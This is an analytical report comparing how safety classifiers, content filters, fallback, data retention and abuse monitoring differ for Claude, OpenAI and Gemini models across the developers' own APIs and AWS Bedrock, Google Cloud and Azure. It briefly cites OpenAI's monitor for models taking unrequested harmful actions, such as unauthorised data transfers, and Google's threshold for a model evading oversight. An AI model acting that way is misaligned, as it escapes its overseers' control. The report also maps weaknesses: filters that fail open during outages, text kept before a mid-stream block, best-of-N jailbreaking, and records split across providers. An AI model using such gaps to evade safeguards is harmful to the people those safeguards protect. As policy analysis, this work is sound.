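Anthropic's documents make the stronger reading more likely. The company listed Vertex AI among the platforms awaiting the new biology classifier. Its *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* also explains how to retry a refused request on another Claude model. Anthropic's retry software works on every platform by checking for the stop reason "refusal", so Google must pass that signal on. None of this evidence is as explicit as AWS's statement about Fable 5.1.

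The list of platforms is the only one of these sources that includes a biology classifier by name, and it doesn't specify how strictly Google applies it. To confirm that the classifier was active, a customer on the Google-managed service would have to send a borderline request and read the category in the reply.

Google Cloud customers can also buy a version of Claude that Anthropic operates. Google Cloud promotes the Google-managed version to customers who want Google to process their data within its own boundary, and the Anthropic-managed version to those who want the features of Anthropic's own platform. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, inference for the Anthropic-managed version also runs on Google Cloud.

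The choice probably affects safeguards, though neither company explains how. Anthropic can presumably change a classifier itself on the service it manages, but it has to rely on Google to install the change on the Google-managed service. A tester who reports a result for "Claude on Vertex AI" should specify which of the two services they tested.

### Foundry's two hosting options

On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates every Claude model, so Microsoft doesn't need to run the classifiers for it. Customers choose whether Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's infrastructure ("Hosted on Azure") or on its own ("Hosted on Anthropic"). For models that offer both, Azure is the default.

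Anthropic says that when its models run on Azure, the prompts and replies it retains stay on Azure's infrastructure, including content that its safety systems have flagged for staff review. Information that contains no prompts or replies, such as "safety classifier scores", goes to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. This is good evidence that Anthropic's classifiers run on Azure-hosted models, because it could hardly have these scores unless the classifiers were checking the traffic.

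Azure hosts only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, while the Fable models run on Anthropic's own infrastructure. A company that chose Foundry to keep its flagged content on Azure therefore can't assume that the content will stay there when it uses Fable.

The arrangement makes it more likely that Fable's classifiers on Foundry resemble those on Anthropic's API, since Anthropic runs both on its own machines. It doesn't guarantee that they are always identical. Foundry was also waiting for the new biology classifier in August, and Anthropic made no exception for models that it hosts itself.

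Azure hosting also removes some features, such as code execution and newer web search tools. Anthropic lists no difference in safety classifiers between the two options. The omission is mildly reassuring because Anthropic documents the other differences carefully, but it doesn't confirm that the classifiers are the same.

Microsoft's own content filters don't apply to Claude by default, at least according to guidance Microsoft published while Claude was in preview on Foundry. Microsoft told customers to set up filters themselves. The guidance covered models up to Claude Opus 4.5, so it is weaker evidence about newer ones. A customer who didn't set up filters would still have had Anthropic's safeguards, but no Microsoft filter for things like hate speech or violence.

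The arrangement that favours parity on Foundry has put off some European customers. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. InfoQ pointed out that Anthropic processes the data even under Azure hosting, and that customer text flagged for safety could leave Azure for review. Anthropic now says it stores flagged content on Azure. Both accounts can be true if the stored copy stays on Azure while Anthropic's reviewers read it from elsewhere.

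Anthropic can most easily run its own classifiers and review what they flag when it operates the model itself. But a bank or hospital with strict rules about outside processors may want to avoid that arrangement. It might prefer Bedrock, where AWS keeps the data, and would then depend on AWS to run the classifiers properly.

### What the user receives after a block

The clearest functional difference between the channels is fallback, which hands a blocked request to another model. On its own API and the Anthropic-managed Google service, Anthropic can do this within a single request if the customer turns on server-side fallback. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation also listed Claude Platform on AWS, which the current instructions don't mention by name. Server-side fallback isn't available on Bedrock, the Google-managed service or Foundry.

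Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry and evidently runs its classifiers there, but it doesn't offer server-side fallback under either hosting option. So the lack of server-side fallback on Bedrock or the Google-managed service isn't a sign that the classifiers are absent there.

Suppose a pharmaceutical company has built an assistant on Fable 5.1, and a chemist asks about the toxicity of a possible drug. The biology classifier blocks the request before the model replies. If the company uses Anthropic's own API and has turned fallback on, Anthropic sends the same request to Claude Opus 5, the model it currently substitutes on blocked biology and chemistry requests. The chemist sees an answer, and the response identifies the model that wrote it.

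On Bedrock, the company's software instead receives a response with no text and the stop reason "refusal". If the company hasn't prepared for this, the chemist may see a blank message. But the company can write a few lines of code that send the request to Opus 5, or use Anthropic's retry software. The chemist then gets much the same answer as on Anthropic's API. Fable 5.1 doesn't answer the question in either case.

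Fallback doesn't weaken the block, because the substitute, Opus, is less capable and has its own safeguards, so it can refuse the request too. Anthropic doesn't recommend a substitute for some categories, such as attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and there the refusal stands. A customer who builds the retry can send a blocked request to any model, including another company's model with weak safeguards, but that customer could have used such a model from the start.

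If anything, a channel without automatic fallback gives less help with a sensitive question to a customer who hasn't set fallback up. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but customers of its API have to request it. Until they do, they get the same refusal as Bedrock customers, with no fallback.

When a model on Bedrock refuses a request, AWS sometimes includes a token that refunds part of the cost of having a second model process a long conversation. According to AWS, the customer must use the token within five minutes. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the models to which a customer can redirect a request that Fable 5.1 has refused. Software can look up the permitted models through Anthropic's own API, but not through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry.

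If a classifier blocks a reply partway through, a customer who receives the reply as the model writes it already has the text before the block. Anthropic tells customers to discard that text, but somebody looking for dangerous information will keep it. Any classifier that works on a reply in progress has this limit, on Anthropic's own API as much as on the clouds. The operator can reduce the problem by setting the classifier to act early.

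Fallback can also mislead people who compare Anthropic's API with the clouds. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a tool for testing AI models, which can turn on Anthropic's server-side fallback. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect ignores that setting on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure and displays a warning. A researcher who ran the same test on every platform could therefore record answers from Opus on Anthropic's API and refusals on the clouds, making the clouds appear stricter even if the same classifiers had blocked the same requests.

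The error can carry over to later questions in a conversation. After one fallback, Anthropic's API usually sends that conversation to the substitute for about an hour without trying Fable again. The tester may be measuring Opus's safeguards while believing the answers come from Fable. Testers can avoid both mistakes by checking which model wrote each reply or by leaving fallback off on every channel.

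### Thirty days of retained conversations

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required that all prompts and replies for what it calls "covered models" be kept for 30 days on every platform where it offers them. These models include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos models. AWS (2026) also says the extra policies on retention, safety review and access apply to covered models wherever they are offered.

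Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards around it, so anyone who gets past them gains access to unusually dangerous abilities. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Each variation may look unremarkable alone, but the series is easy to recognise. Anthropic also says that its systems can detect espionage by states and large extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests.

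The rule is the same on every platform, but the place where the record ends up is not.

| Channel | Where the customer permits retention | Where the retained content stays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Workspace | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Workspace | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Account in each region, or project | Within AWS |
| Google's Agent Platform | Google Cloud environment | Within Google Cloud |
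| Microsoft Foundry | Azure subscription | Presumably with Anthropic for Fable, which Anthropic hosts |

On Bedrock, Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but AWS does the reviewing and doesn't show Anthropic the content. Splitting the records between companies helps an attacker who divides a plan among channels, but it probably doesn't make best-of-N attacks, which try many versions of one prompt, much harder to detect. If someone spread 600 versions of a prompt equally over Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google Cloud, each operator would still see 200 near-copies.

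Customers objected to the policy from the start, most strongly on Bedrock, where AWS told them at launch to let it share their data with Anthropic. Companies had often chosen Bedrock because AWS kept model developers away from their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that without this separation Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". A commenter who handled health data said US privacy rules might require a new contract with Anthropic, and a German practitioner called the condition a deal breaker. InfoQ added that security teams had received no advance notice.

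AWS removed the main cause of these complaints when it took over the review and stopped sharing the data. But some customers couldn't accept any company retaining their data. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic had received significant pushback from businesses and spent hundreds of hours working with them on an alternative.

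The alternative is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, eligible customers will be able to keep the record in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems will still search it for signs of misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons or the use of stolen credentials. These systems will send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate without Anthropic's employees reading the conversations.

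Anthropic says it designed these controls to work the same way whether a customer buys Claude directly or through a cloud. It is less explicit about whether its classifiers do. However, these controls are for monitoring after Claude replies, and they don't affect which requests the classifiers block.

The new scheme requires more trust in the customer. A bank's security team has a strong reason to act on a warning that a criminal is using the bank's stolen credentials, but it may be slower to act if the warning concerns a senior colleague. Anthropic's description doesn't cover what happens if a customer ignores a serious warning. Limiting the scheme to eligible customers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

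Until the new system was ready, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention of their conversations. AWS scheduled this exemption on Bedrock to last until December 31, 2026. The classifiers could still block individual requests, but nobody could search the conversations afterwards for a pattern. Anthropic had given the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as one reason for monitoring, so the exemption left no record of conversations on some of the accounts that thieves would want.

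The gap may already be closing. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

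## Are OpenAI's models filtered the same way on Azure and Bedrock?

The general filters on OpenAI's models differ between the two clouds. On Azure, Microsoft checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by default, and customers need its approval to turn the filter off. On Bedrock, customers decide whether to add such a filter. Biology and cyber safeguards are better documented on Bedrock, where AWS says OpenAI's models come with real-time misuse safeguards. Microsoft doesn't mention such safeguards in its descriptions of the filter or in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. They probably run on Azure too, but the evidence is indirect.

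### What OpenAI runs on its own API

*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI released with the model on September 3, is the most detailed public account of the company's current safeguards. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, even when a user tries a jailbreak. It also trained a stricter version of this behaviour into the same model, which it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. In the stricter version, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do. A cloud company that hosts Astra presumably receives both behaviours with the weights, but somebody still has to decide which accounts get the stricter one.

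OpenAI also runs separate classifiers, which it calls the misuse monitor, to catch replies that give dangerous help with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on one of these subjects. If it does, a slower reasoning model assesses what kind of threat the reply could contribute to and blocks the reply if the risk is high.

The misuse monitor blocks some dual-use help that OpenAI hasn't trained Astra to refuse, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. For customers outside OpenAI's trusted-access schemes, it also blocks help with combining several exploits into one attack. If a cloud company ran the same weights without the monitor, its customers could get answers that OpenAI's own API blocks.

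Some of OpenAI's classifiers read the model's activations, as do probes that Anthropic has tested. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses a reply when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming. It then runs a separate check and either blocks the reply or lets it continue. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each one.

A misalignment monitor deals with a different danger, that Astra will do something harmful that the user never asked for. It checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs such as unauthorised transfers of sensitive data. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the model, so harm may occur before it intervenes. According to OpenAI, users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue, while a task that runs through the API stops.

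Coverage by the misalignment monitor varies even within OpenAI's own API. Customers can reach Astra through the Responses API or the Chat Completions API, but OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Chat Completions because, OpenAI says, the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On the Responses API, if nothing in a customer's requests links them together, the monitor can still send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

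Besides using these real-time safeguards, OpenAI may review accounts that reach a certain level of biology or cyber risk, automatically and sometimes by hand. It may then monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced capabilities, or ban it. A business that serves many people through one account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one abuser without cutting off the rest.

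For general harms such as hate and violence, OpenAI offers a moderation endpoint, a separate, optional service that a customer's software can call to check a text. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and the customer decides what to do with the scores.

OpenAI's evidence that its safeguards work comes mainly from tests on systems it set up itself. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. Four private companies attacked the safeguards through a special testing API, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't break these results down by channel, so they show little about Azure or Bedrock.

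### Azure's content filter

Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure and adds its own filter. Microsoft says a group of classifiers checks both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate the text in each category as safe, low, medium or high severity.

By default, the filter blocks text in prompts and replies that it rates medium or high in any category. According to Microsoft, the default settings also cover jailbreak attempts in prompts, and known text, such as song lyrics, and known code in replies.

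When the filter blocks a prompt, Azure returns an error with HTTP status 400 and the code "content_filter". When it blocks a reply, the request still counts as successful, but Azure normally withholds the text and gives "content_filter" as the finish reason. If the filter blocks a reply partway through, the customer keeps any text already received, as with Claude.

Customers can set different limits for prompts and replies. For example, a crisis helpline might let callers describe self-harm in detail but strictly limit what the model writes back.

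| Setting | Severity that Azure blocks | Microsoft's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Low, medium and high | Not needed |
| Default | Medium and high | Not needed |
| Loosest without approval | High | Not needed |
| Annotate only | None, but the response still carries the ratings | Needed |
| No filter | None | Needed |

Even if nobody switches the filter off, Azure returns the model's answer unfiltered when the filter is down or takes too long. The response then includes an error message. Many businesses would accept this from a filter for offensive content because they don't want their whole service to stop. It would be a poor design for a framework safeguard, since a patient attacker could wait for an outage.

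Microsoft's filter has no category for biology or cyber misuse. It might still catch a request that openly describes an attack, because the violence category includes weapons and instructions for mass harm. The jailbreak detector looks for tricks such as asking the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, so it could stop some attempts to get biology or cyber help. But the filter would probably rate a calmly worded question about laboratory technique as safe.

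A customer who moves from OpenAI's moderation endpoint to Azure can't just copy the old settings. Jimstacy2 (2024) asked how Azure's severity levels correspond to the endpoint's scores in a Microsoft forum post, *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. A Microsoft employee replied that there is no direct mapping, but suggested treating scores from 0.3 to 0.7 as medium severity and higher scores as high.

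Even that rough mapping is doubtful, because the scales measure different things. OpenAI's score measures confidence that a text breaks its policy, while Azure's rating measures how severe the text is. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is an angry message that calls someone stupid. A classifier could be almost certain that such a message is abusive and score it near 1, even though the message is mild.

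### Abuse monitoring and its waiver

Microsoft also looks for customers who repeatedly misuse the models. According to its 2025 description of the process, classifiers first rate prompts and replies for harm. Software then scores each customer's use over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for example, raise the score.

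Another AI model may review a sample of the suspicious conversations. If the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable, authorised Microsoft employees may read the conversations. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. It can suspend customers who do neither, or whose abuse is severe or recurs.

Customers who don't want Microsoft's staff to read their conversations, or have no right to allow it, can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which removes human review. The automated checks continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate. A poison-control centre, for instance, might trigger many warnings that a human reviewer would quickly dismiss. Without that review, the centre could receive mistaken notices, and Microsoft could miss real abuse that its software can't clearly identify.

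This waiver is separate from permission to switch off the content filter, and each has its own application form. A customer with both would still face the model's trained refusals, Microsoft's automated monitoring, and any OpenAI classifiers that run on Azure.

### One prompt, two results

Suppose a museum has built a tool on Astra that summarises historical testimony, and a visitor asks for a summary of a survivor's account of the Warsaw ghetto. On OpenAI's own API, the visitor would almost certainly get one. The model has no reason to refuse, the misuse monitor screens for biology, chemistry and cyber threats, and the museum hasn't called the moderation endpoint.

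On Azure, the same prompt could give the visitor an error instead of a summary. Microsoft classes historical references to the Holocaust as medium-severity violence, even if the text doesn't endorse or glorify it, and the default filter blocks medium severity. This follows from Microsoft's written definitions, but the classifier might treat the prompt differently in practice, since Microsoft also lists history and education among the contexts in which violent terms are safe.

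Azure is stricter than OpenAI's own API here by default, but the museum could fix the problem without Microsoft's approval by setting the filter to block only high-severity violence.

Azure could also be more permissive. For example, a virologist might ask Astra why cultures of a respiratory virus keep failing. OpenAI gives this kind of troubleshooting as an example of what its misuse monitor restricts, but Azure's filter has no category for it. If OpenAI's monitor doesn't run on Azure, only the model's training could stop it from answering.

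### Does OpenAI's misuse monitor run on Azure?

At launch, OpenAI said customers could get Astra on Azure and Bedrock as well as through its own API. But the safeguards section of the system card, which says OpenAI scans "all conversations" for misuse, names only ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says misalignment monitoring covers all tool use in "our external deployment of Astra", but doesn't specify whether that includes conversations on Azure, where Microsoft runs the model.

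Microsoft is no clearer about whether OpenAI's classifiers run on Azure. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that Microsoft's own controls, including content filtering and monitoring, complement OpenAI's "model-level work". That phrase might cover OpenAI's classifiers or only its training, and the announcement doesn't mention a biology or cyber classifier. On September 3, Microsoft was still limiting Astra to customers in a restricted programme, but by mid-September it had opened the model to all Foundry customers. If Azure lacks a classifier, Microsoft therefore can't rely on selective access to make up for it.

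If an announcement doesn't mention a safeguard, that is only weak evidence that the safeguard is missing. AWS's short notice *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) doesn't describe the model's safeguards, but AWS's longer launch post does.

OpenAI's monitor, or something equivalent, probably runs on Azure. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with Critical cyber capability, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen them. Letting Microsoft sell the same model to every Azure customer without those safeguards would have undermined that effort. AWS evidently agreed to run such safeguards, so OpenAI could presumably have asked Microsoft to do the same.

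The main reason for doubt is that classifiers that read activations have to run next to the model, so Microsoft would have to operate them and install a new set for each model. Microsoft already had its own filter and abuse monitoring on Azure, and the companies might have agreed to rely more on those. That would be a serious weakness unless Microsoft had added biology and cyber classifiers to them. Azure probably has some classifier of this kind for Astra, but these documents don't show how closely it matches OpenAI's.

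The answer matters most for models older than Astra, because their training gives them less protection against jailbreaks. OpenAI tested how often its models refused adversarial prompts with the production classifiers switched off:

| Type of prompt | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage because OpenAI chose prompts designed to break its earlier models. On a different set of severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely about 94% of the time. A channel without the misuse monitor would therefore still stop most careless or casual misuse of GPT-5.6, but someone with a good jailbreak would find misuse much easier there than on OpenAI's own API.

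A customer could look for OpenAI's misuse monitor on Azure by checking the general filter's ratings. If Azure stops a reply about virology, but the filter rates it safe in all four categories and reports no jailbreak or protected material, something else must have stopped it, possibly the monitor.

### What AWS says about Bedrock

OpenAI's frontier models are newer to Bedrock. Amazon (2026) offered them in a limited preview from April 28. GPT-5.5 became generally available in June (AWS, *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available*, 2026). GPT-5.6 followed on July 9 and Astra on September 8.

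AWS has been more explicit than Microsoft about the safeguards that come with these models. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* lists trained refusals, real-time misuse classifiers, continuous monitoring and action against accounts. It says that on Bedrock "these protections sit on top of hardware-level security", which implies that all of them are present there.

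AWS similarly says in *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* that automated safeguards look for misuse of Astra in real time, can pause or stop activity, and "work within the Amazon Bedrock service boundary". The last phrase suggests that the safeguards run inside AWS's systems, which fits AWS's promise that customers don't have to share data with OpenAI.

Copies of both launch posts on a website of HKU SPACE, the University of Hong Kong's continuing-education school, list an OpenAI employee among the three authors, so OpenAI probably agreed with the descriptions. The descriptions are still promotional, and AWS gives no block rates to support them.

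Amazon says eligible customers can get GPT-5.6 Sol on Bedrock with safeguards "calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work", another sign that Bedrock runs adjustable safeguards.

AWS's description is much less detailed than OpenAI's. It doesn't mention the stricter refusals that OpenAI switches on for high-risk accounts. AWS would presumably have to choose which accounts get them on Bedrock, because OpenAI doesn't see the conversations there.

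AWS also doesn't name the misalignment monitor. It says its safeguards can "pause or stop activity", which sounds like that monitor because it can pause an agent mid-task. But AWS presents these safeguards as protection against misuse. It may be describing both monitors in one sentence, or Bedrock may have only the misuse monitor.

If the misalignment monitor does run on Bedrock, its coverage could depend on which API the customer uses. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the Responses and Chat Completions APIs, which OpenAI also offers, and AWS's own Converse API. OpenAI doesn't monitor Chat Completions for misalignment, so AWS might not either. In its description of the monitor, OpenAI doesn't indicate how it would treat Converse. An agent could therefore lose a safeguard when its owner moves it from OpenAI's Responses API to Chat Completions or Converse on Bedrock, even if AWS follows OpenAI's design.

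Codex raises a similar difficulty because customers can keep using OpenAI's Codex app while AWS runs the model. AWS doesn't say in its launch post what happens if the monitor pauses a task. The user might get a chance to review it, as Codex users can on OpenAI's service, or the task might stop, as it would on the API.

### Who watches GPT accounts on Bedrock?

When a classifier flags a conversation with one of OpenAI's frontier models, AWS keeps the conversation for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. AWS says in its GPT-5.6 post that OpenAI requires this, so OpenAI evidently sets some conditions for how AWS monitors customers. AWS doesn't say whether the classifier is OpenAI's or its own. An older version of AWS's abuse-detection page described AWS classifiers for harmful content such as incitement to violence.

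AWS monitors Astra less closely than Claude Fable 5, for which it normally keeps every conversation. If someone split a plan for a cyberattack into small questions, none of which triggered a classifier, AWS could later search the full Fable 5 record and see how the questions fit together. If the same questions went to Astra, AWS would have kept none of them for abuse detection.

AWS's employees don't normally read flagged GPT conversations. Except for images that may show child sexual abuse, AWS says they review content only for models whose developer requires it, and it lists only versions of Claude Fable. OpenAI reviews some high-risk accounts by hand on its own API, and Microsoft's staff may read difficult cases on Azure unless the customer has a waiver. Judging by the companies' stated policies, human review of GPT models is therefore weaker on Bedrock. A human reviewer might recognise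 a malicious plan that software misses, but might also never see it among thousands of flagged conversations.

Eligible customers can ask AWS not to keep even the flagged conversations. AWS decides for each account and model "in coordination with the model provider", so OpenAI presumably takes part in the decision. With zero retention, only the real-time safeguards remain, as with Claude.

### Bedrock Guardrails

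Bedrock Guardrails is separate from the safeguards that AWS attributes to OpenAI, so removing a guardrail wouldn't switch off OpenAI's misuse classifiers. AWS lists guardrails among the controls customers can use with OpenAI's models on Bedrock, along with access management, encryption and logging.

In the museum example, a customer on Bedrock who hasn't set up a guardrail would probably get the summary, just as on OpenAI's own API. A company that moves from Azure to Bedrock therefore has to add its own filter to keep screening for general harms. This is easy to overlook because Microsoft now also uses the word "guardrails" for its Azure filter, whose default settings apply without any action by the customer.

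## Do Gemini and Grok have the same safeguards on cloud platforms?

Google leaves Gemini's general content filters off by default on both its own API and Vertex AI, but they work somewhat differently on the two platforms once a customer turns them on. Google also says that all Gemini models have protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that customers can't disable, so both platforms probably have them. There is less evidence about xAI's Grok models. Microsoft adds a general filter by default to many models in Foundry's catalogue, probably including Grok, but Foundry may lack the safeguards that xAI runs around Grok on its own API.

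Gemini is a useful test case because Google develops the model and runs both the developer API and the cloud platform. Any difference in safeguards therefore can't be due to a cloud company lacking the developer's classifiers or the developer lacking access to the servers.

### Gemini's adjustable filters

Google sells Gemini to its cloud customers through Vertex AI and to developers more generally through the Gemini API. It sometimes calls the cloud version the Gemini API too, so developers have to check which service a page describes. According to Google's *Safety settings* and Google's *Safety and content filters*, the two channels offer these filters:

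| | Gemini API (October 2026) | Vertex AI (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content, jailbreak | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content |
| Default from Gemini 2.5 onwards | Off | Off |
| What the adjustable filters check | Prompts and replies | Replies |
| Basis for blocking | Probability of harm | Probability or severity, unless the customer chooses probability alone |
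| Always blocked | "Core harms", such as content that endangers children | Child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information |
| Who can turn off adjustable blocking | Any customer | Any customer |
| Result of a blocked reply | An error | A response with the text removed and a reason code |

In July 2024, Google by default blocked content on the Gemini API that had a medium or high probability of being unsafe. By November 2025, it had dropped that default for newer stable models but kept it for others. Google now says its models are safe enough that most customers don't need the extra filters.

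The change may confuse some Vertex AI customers because a code sample on Google's page still labels the medium threshold as the default, while the main text lists the default for recent models as "off". The label is probably outdated, but a developer who relied on it could think a filter was running when it wasn't.

The two channels also filter replies by different criteria. The Gemini API's filter rates only how likely a text is to be harmful. In Google's example, it might give "The robot punched me" a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second sentence describes a worse injury. Vertex AI rates both probability and severity, and by default it blocks a reply if either rating reaches the customer's threshold.

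At the same threshold, Vertex AI therefore blocks every reply that the Gemini API would block, and some that it wouldn't, as long as both channels give the text the same ratings. In Google's sample output for Vertex AI, a reply scores 0.11 for the probability of hate speech, which counts as negligible, and 0.28 for severity, which counts as low. At the strictest setting, Vertex AI's hate speech filter would block this reply because of its severity, but the Gemini API's hate speech filter would let it through. (The same reply also has a high probability of being dangerous content, so the filter for that category could block it on either channel.)

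When customers set Vertex AI's filter in Google Cloud's web console instead of through the API, it considers only probability and doesn't apply the stricter rule. Google may therefore start blocking some replies when a developer moves prompts from the console to the API, even if the threshold stays the same. Google said in June that models older than Gemini 1.5 also used probability alone by default.

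The Gemini API is stricter in other ways. It can block a harmful prompt even if the model's reply would have been harmless, but Google describes Vertex AI's adjustable filters only as checks on replies. The Gemini API also has an adjustable filter for jailbreak attempts, which Google doesn't list for Vertex AI.

Some of these differences may come from the programming interface rather than the channel. Google's instructions for the Gemini API use the newer Interactions API, while its filter examples for Vertex AI use the older GenerateContent interface. Vertex AI supports both interfaces for recent models, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, so the jailbreak filter may also be available on Vertex AI. A fair test would use the same interface on both channels.

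Google restricts the BLOCK_NONE setting on Vertex AI, which returns Google's ratings without blocking anything. The restriction does little to prevent misuse because any customer can choose OFF, which also blocks nothing. It mainly affects customers who want to use the ratings to build their own filter.

### Protections that customers can't turn off

Someone who wants help with a weapon can leave the adjustable filters off on either channel, so the Google protections that customers can't turn off matter more for preventing catastrophic misuse.

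Google makes the broadest claim in *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for developers who use its Firebase app-building tools. It says all Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and child exploitation. According to Google, these protections apply to every prompt and reply, and customers can't change them.

This is good evidence that both channels have some protection of this kind, because Google makes no exception for Vertex AI. It doesn't show that the protections are equally strong. "Built-in" could also refer mainly to the model's trained refusals, although applying protections to "all prompts and responses" sounds more like a separate check. Vetted security teams, however, can get versions of Gemini with looser cyber restrictions.

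Google can run its most specialised safeguards on both its own API and its cloud platform because it controls the servers for both. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that check the model's activations for signs of cyber misuse. In one test, a probe that passed only uncertain cases to the small model Gemini Flash made better predictions than Flash alone, using about a fiftieth of the computing power.

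The researchers say their findings helped Google deploy probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini". That phrase could cover both APIs or only Google's own apps. But cost is unlikely to have kept the probes off Vertex AI, and Google wouldn't have to give another company access to them to use them there.

### What Google reports about Gemini 4 Argon

Google first released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google said releasing such a capable model safely required "a phased approach". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that vetted defenders could use the model without its usual guardrails, so this release doesn't show whether ordinary customers have the same safeguards on cloud platforms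 as on Google's own API.

Google opened Argon to developers through the Gemini API on October 13. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching three thresholds in its safety framework. Two concern misuse, in which the model could significantly help attackers carry out high-impact cyberattacks or provide information that helps people cause severe biological harm. The third concerns the model's own potential to undermine or evade human oversight.

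According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first uses classifiers to analyse a request to Argon and the conversation around it, then uses probes inside the model to find dangerous requests that look harmless. Google also monitors the model's reasoning while it works and can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous. Google says Argon blocks more requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than its earlier models did.

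It is less clear whether Google tested all this on both channels. The misuse safeguards chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how much harmful content the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks. Google divides these sections by type of harm, not by channel. According to thezvi's summary, Argon's model card, a shorter document, lists Google's apps, the API and "Gemini for business" as places to use Argon. "Gemini for business" may include Vertex AI, where Argon was available by mid-November.

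Google's earlier model cards list both channels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists the Gemini API and Vertex AI, the latter under its new name. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also lists both, under different terms of service. These lists don't show that Google compared the two channels, though readers will naturally assume that the safeguards Google reports for a model apply on both.

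Google's product range provides better evidence for cyber safeguards. Its cloud customers can choose the standard version of Argon or, with Google's approval, a "cyber-permissive" version. Google would have little reason to require approval if the standard version were equally permissive on the same platform. The standard version must therefore have some cyber restrictions on Vertex AI, whether Google trained them into the model or enforces them with classifiers. There is no similar evidence for biology safeguards.

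Google has published less about the models that followed. It made Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon generally available on its cloud between November 10 and 18, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* had no card for any of them on November 23. When Google announced Carbon, it linked to the safety report for the Gemini 4 family, according to Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores*. Google built Carbon on Argon, so the two probably share many safeguards. But Google describes Carbon as its most capable model, and tests of Argon's safeguards don't show how well they work on a more capable model.

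Monitoring can also vary between customers on Vertex AI. For ordinary Gemini models, Google may log suspicious prompts and have employees read them, but by default it doesn't log prompts for this purpose if the customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement. Google might therefore have no record that would help it spot a pattern of misuse on those accounts. Google has a separate monitoring process for its "Frontier Models", which include Neon, so the exemption may not apply to them.

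In November, Google also began letting Vertex AI customers attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests, so that Google can act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI can do the same on its own API.

### Grok and Microsoft's default filter

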